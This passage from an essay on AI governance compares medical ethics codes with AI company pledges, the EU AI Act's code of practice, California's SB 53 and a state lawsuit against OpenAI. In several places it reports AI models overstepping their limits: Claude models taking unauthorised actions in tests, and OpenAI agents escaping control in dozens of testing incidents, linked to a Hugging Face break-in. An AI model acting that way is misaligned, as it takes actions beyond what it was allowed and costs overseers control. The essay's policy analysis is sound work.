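Defenders of professional codes can answer that most of this evidence was gathered too soon to show an effect. On their view, a code hardly changes researchers who are already senior when it appears, but it changes what teachers tell the next generation, until newcomers regard committee review as a normal part of research. It also helps a junior doctor to object, because "the Declaration forbids this" is easier to say to a professor than "I think you are wrong".

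The record fits this account fairly well. Sri Lankan theses first mentioned ethics approval 25 years after the WMA adopted the Declaration, and the share mentioning it then rose for a decade. Dental trials followed a similar path. But new laws, new funding rules and the spread of ethics committees would have produced the same gradual rise. People can also object without a code. The three doctors in Brooklyn refused to inject cancer cells in 1963, before the Declaration existed.

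Better evidence would come from comparing people who work under the same rules but trained at different times. If codes change behaviour slowly, through training, doctors who studied the Declaration as students should obtain consent more carefully than older colleagues in the same hospital, even when nobody checks. Researchers could measure this by asking patients what they understood. They would also have to allow for age, since younger doctors may differ in other ways. A medical school could also introduce a course on the Declaration in randomly chosen classes first, then follow the graduates for ten years.

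Testing whether a code helps dissenters would require collecting objections, including those that failed. Hospitals could record how often staff cited the code when they challenged a study, and whether those challenges succeeded more often than others. If objectors rarely cite the code, or lose just as often when they do, the claim that it helps them is wrong.

AI companies could start keeping such records now. California requires the largest developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, and any company with one could publish how many reports cited a written rule and what managers did about those reports. That would produce some evidence within a year or two. A new generation of engineers would take much longer to absorb a code. If it took 25 years, as in Sri Lanka, a code adopted in 2027 would begin to show results in 2052.

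## AI company pledges and the laws that back them

No association of AI engineers has yet written a code for frontier work that it could enforce. Most written limits on that work are company pledges, which are voluntary promises about a firm's own conduct. AI companies have joined four prominent sets of pledges since 2023. The European Union and California have begun to turn such promises into legal duties.

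### Four sets of promises

| Pledge | Companies | Deadline | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 16, including later signatories | None for most promises | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20, including later signatories | Safety framework by February 2025 | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
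| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Accounts differ | None reported | None |

In 2023 the companies agreed to have specialists attack new models before release to find dangers, to share what they learned about risks, to guard unreleased weights against theft, and to publish what each model could and could not safely do. They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, give outsiders a way to report flaws, research social harms, and develop AI for problems such as cancer. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then available. The companies meant to keep these promises until laws on roughly the same subjects took effect.

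The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit, come closer to forbidding research than the other three pledges, though each company sets its own limit on risk. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that defines which risks from its models it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below its limit, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

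President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. The accord deals mostly with checks on the companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls on its models, an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The signatories added that it might make sense to write these steps into law "over time".

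The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed an internal safety team, hired its auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The target for the board committee is softer, as each company "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

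Neither deadline had passed in early December 2026, so it is too soon to judge whether the companies have complied. Meeting the first deadline could also have little effect, because the companies have not agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is fair because each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

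Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the idea at a state dinner and then drafted the text. Stan adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Doctors also wrote their own code, the Declaration of Helsinki, but the World Medical Association did not sell the treatments its members tested.

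The Dumfries House Principles are vaguer. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published these ten principles on 4 December 2026, after King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to stay responsible for the most consequential decisions.

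Reports conflict on whether anyone signed the principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the text has no list of signatories. The difference hardly matters, because an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken a principle this general.

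### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues turned the oldest set of pledges, the eight from 2023, into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was about 53%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

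A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, but a company may protect its weights well and keep its methods secret from thieves. A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can describe its tests in detail and still test badly. Counts of ethics statements in medical papers have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should have to disclose, in a form outsiders can verify, how they meet each promise.

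The Seoul commitments contained one promise that anyone could check, which was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In March 2025, the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies that had published one. About eight of the twenty signatories had not, and they faced no consequences.

Other promises from Seoul led to disputes over their wording. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitment to be open about such tests. Google said it was keeping its public commitments, and no body had the authority to decide who was right.

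In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a scorecard for eight companies, covering much more than their pledges. A panel of independent experts graded the companies using 35 indicators, such as the quality of safety tests and the protection of whistleblowers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and Alibaba the lowest, a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems much more capable than people. The institute chose the indicators, so the grades partly reflect its view of the danger, but Wang and colleagues, using a quite different method, also found large differences between companies.

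Scorecards also miss promises that a company has withdrawn. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. Both companies made these changes openly, and Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody if its competitors carried on. That may be true, but a promise of restraint is of little use if it lapses when competitors carry on, which they were always likely to do.

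### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nonetheless delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explains that Anthropic moved the start from November to January mainly to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

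Earlier in the year, Anthropic had already paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

The later delay probably does little to postpone the first dangerous model, because every other company can keep working while Anthropic waits. But Amodei said he wanted better security and alignment in place before training begins, and six weeks might be long enough to fix a serious weakness, depending on what the staff do in that time. One reader, RogerDearnaley, replied to StanislavKrym that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer, which may matter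 more than the dates.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit group on AI standards, had made a similar point about the earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step but that companies needed to spend the extra time on "serious preventative controls". Adler also wanted all the leading companies to follow "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each deciding separately. Anthropic's delay was neither predictable nor easy to verify, since outsiders learned of it from Anthropic after it had begun.

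Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes Amodei asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of the company's own influence, but it fits what is known about the market for researchers. Pressure from recruits would work less well for a long delay, which would set a competitor back far more than adding a safety test.

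Some observers have looked for a commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing of an earlier appeal. In June, Anthropic had called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause, days after it reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A reputation for caution might attract investors and customers, but releasing a model later also delays revenue, so the delay was a more costly signal than the appeal.

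In the same essay, even Amodei proposes a law rather than relying on voluntary restraint. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and govern the pace of development. He rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

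### How the EU's code of practice gained legal weight

The EU has gone further than the United States in connecting a voluntary text to a law. Its AI Act sets legal duties, and a separate voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to fulfil them.

1. The Act imposes duties on every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Since August 2025 such a company has had to document new models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

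2. Independent experts wrote the code, because the Act describes these duties only in general terms. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, a developer of the riskiest models must write a safety framework, assess each model against it and report the results to the EU's AI Office.

3. Companies choose whether to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all.

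4. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies with the Act. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must show by some other means that it fulfils them.

5. The Commission can impose fines. This power began on 2 August 2026, and the maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

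A signatory that breaks the code therefore does not in itself commit an offence, but it loses its easiest proof of compliance and gives the Commission a reason to look more closely. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the law. This is a large improvement on the White House Accord, whose promises Microsoft and Amazon could avoid by not signing.

The Commission does not seem to have fined anyone in the first four months, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The code may also be temporary, because the Act allows formal technical standards to replace it, much as the FDA replaced the Declaration of Helsinki with Good Clinical Practice. The legal duties would remain, but the people who wrote the code would lose their influence over how companies fulfil them.

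### SB 53 and a company's own rules

California's frontier AI act, SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, holds companies to safety commitments they write themselves. Since 1 January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

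In the framework, the company must explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also describe its safeguards and explain how it uses outside assessors, protects model weights, and handles risks from using its models internally. Most other rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

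Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff won't use any model that passes a certain hacking test until an outside team has examined it. In 2025 the company could have skipped the examination and faced only criticism. Now skipping it breaks state law, and the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million. The same maximum applies if the company makes a materially false statement about following its framework. The company must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

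California law does not require the promise to be adequate. A company could set its threshold for hacking ability so high that no model reached it. It could also change its framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company's lawyers would probably recommend wording that left room for judgement, so a law intended to make promises reliable may also make them less specific.

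A dispute over OpenAI shows how much can depend on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high hacking risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it had not been shown to do. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A court could now have to settle the dispute, which before 2026 would have been only about a company's public statements.

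No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 so far. The act may not last in its present form, since Congress has tried several times to override state AI laws. If it succeeded, each framework would become an ordinary company pledge again.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, mainly under much older law. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

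Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI told the public about only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80.

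The fraud claim concerns OpenAI's assurances about safety and security, which Bonta calls deceptive, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If a court agrees, a company's public statements about safety could have legal consequences even if no statute mentions them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

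Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, the total would be about $265,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement, and a million users would bring the total to $5 billion.

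The court order could matter more than the money, because it could require specific safeguards before OpenAI runs another such test. But like Pfizer's settlement in Nigeria, it would come long after the harm. Private plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI. Duball describes a class action in which the plaintiffs accuse the company of breaking California's law against unauthorised computer access and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

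These cases may make other companies more careful about what they test and what they promise. A company that publishes little about safety gives prosecutors fewer statements to use against it. The largest developers have less room to stay quiet, because SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework.

### Should a rule bind the company or the engineer?

All of these pledges and laws mainly bind companies, whereas a professional code binds individuals. (Codes of conduct for AI models, such as the one Microsoft published in draft in September 2026, govern how the model behaves and not what the researcher may do.)

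The argument for binding the company is that it controls the training run. It owns or rents the computers, holds the weights and decides when work begins. Anthropic's managers could delay a run by six weeks with one decision, while engineers acting without them could do so only if nearly everyone able to do the work refused. A company also has information about the whole project, while an engineer who improves one part of the software may not know how colleagues will use it.

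But the company also profits from the training run, so whoever enforces its promise has to make breaking it cost more than keeping it. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, which might affect a decision about a single model but could still look small to managers who believed the next model would decide which company led the industry.

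A doctor can't rewrite the medical code just because other doctors ignore it, but OpenAI and Anthropic could both loosen their own frameworks with their competitors in mind. If engineers were licensed, one who lost a licence would also remain unlicensed at the next employer. A company's pledge covers only its own work, so staff who leave to found a competitor can use what they know without being bound by the pledge.

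Penalties for companies still depend on employees, who are usually the first to know that their company has broken a promise. The attorney general obtained the figure of 80 incidents only after the Hugging Face break-in became public and his office opened an investigation. SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger but does not require them to report anything. The staff who called in July 2026 for a way to slow AI development did not take on a duty to report either. A reporting rule in a professional code could create that duty.
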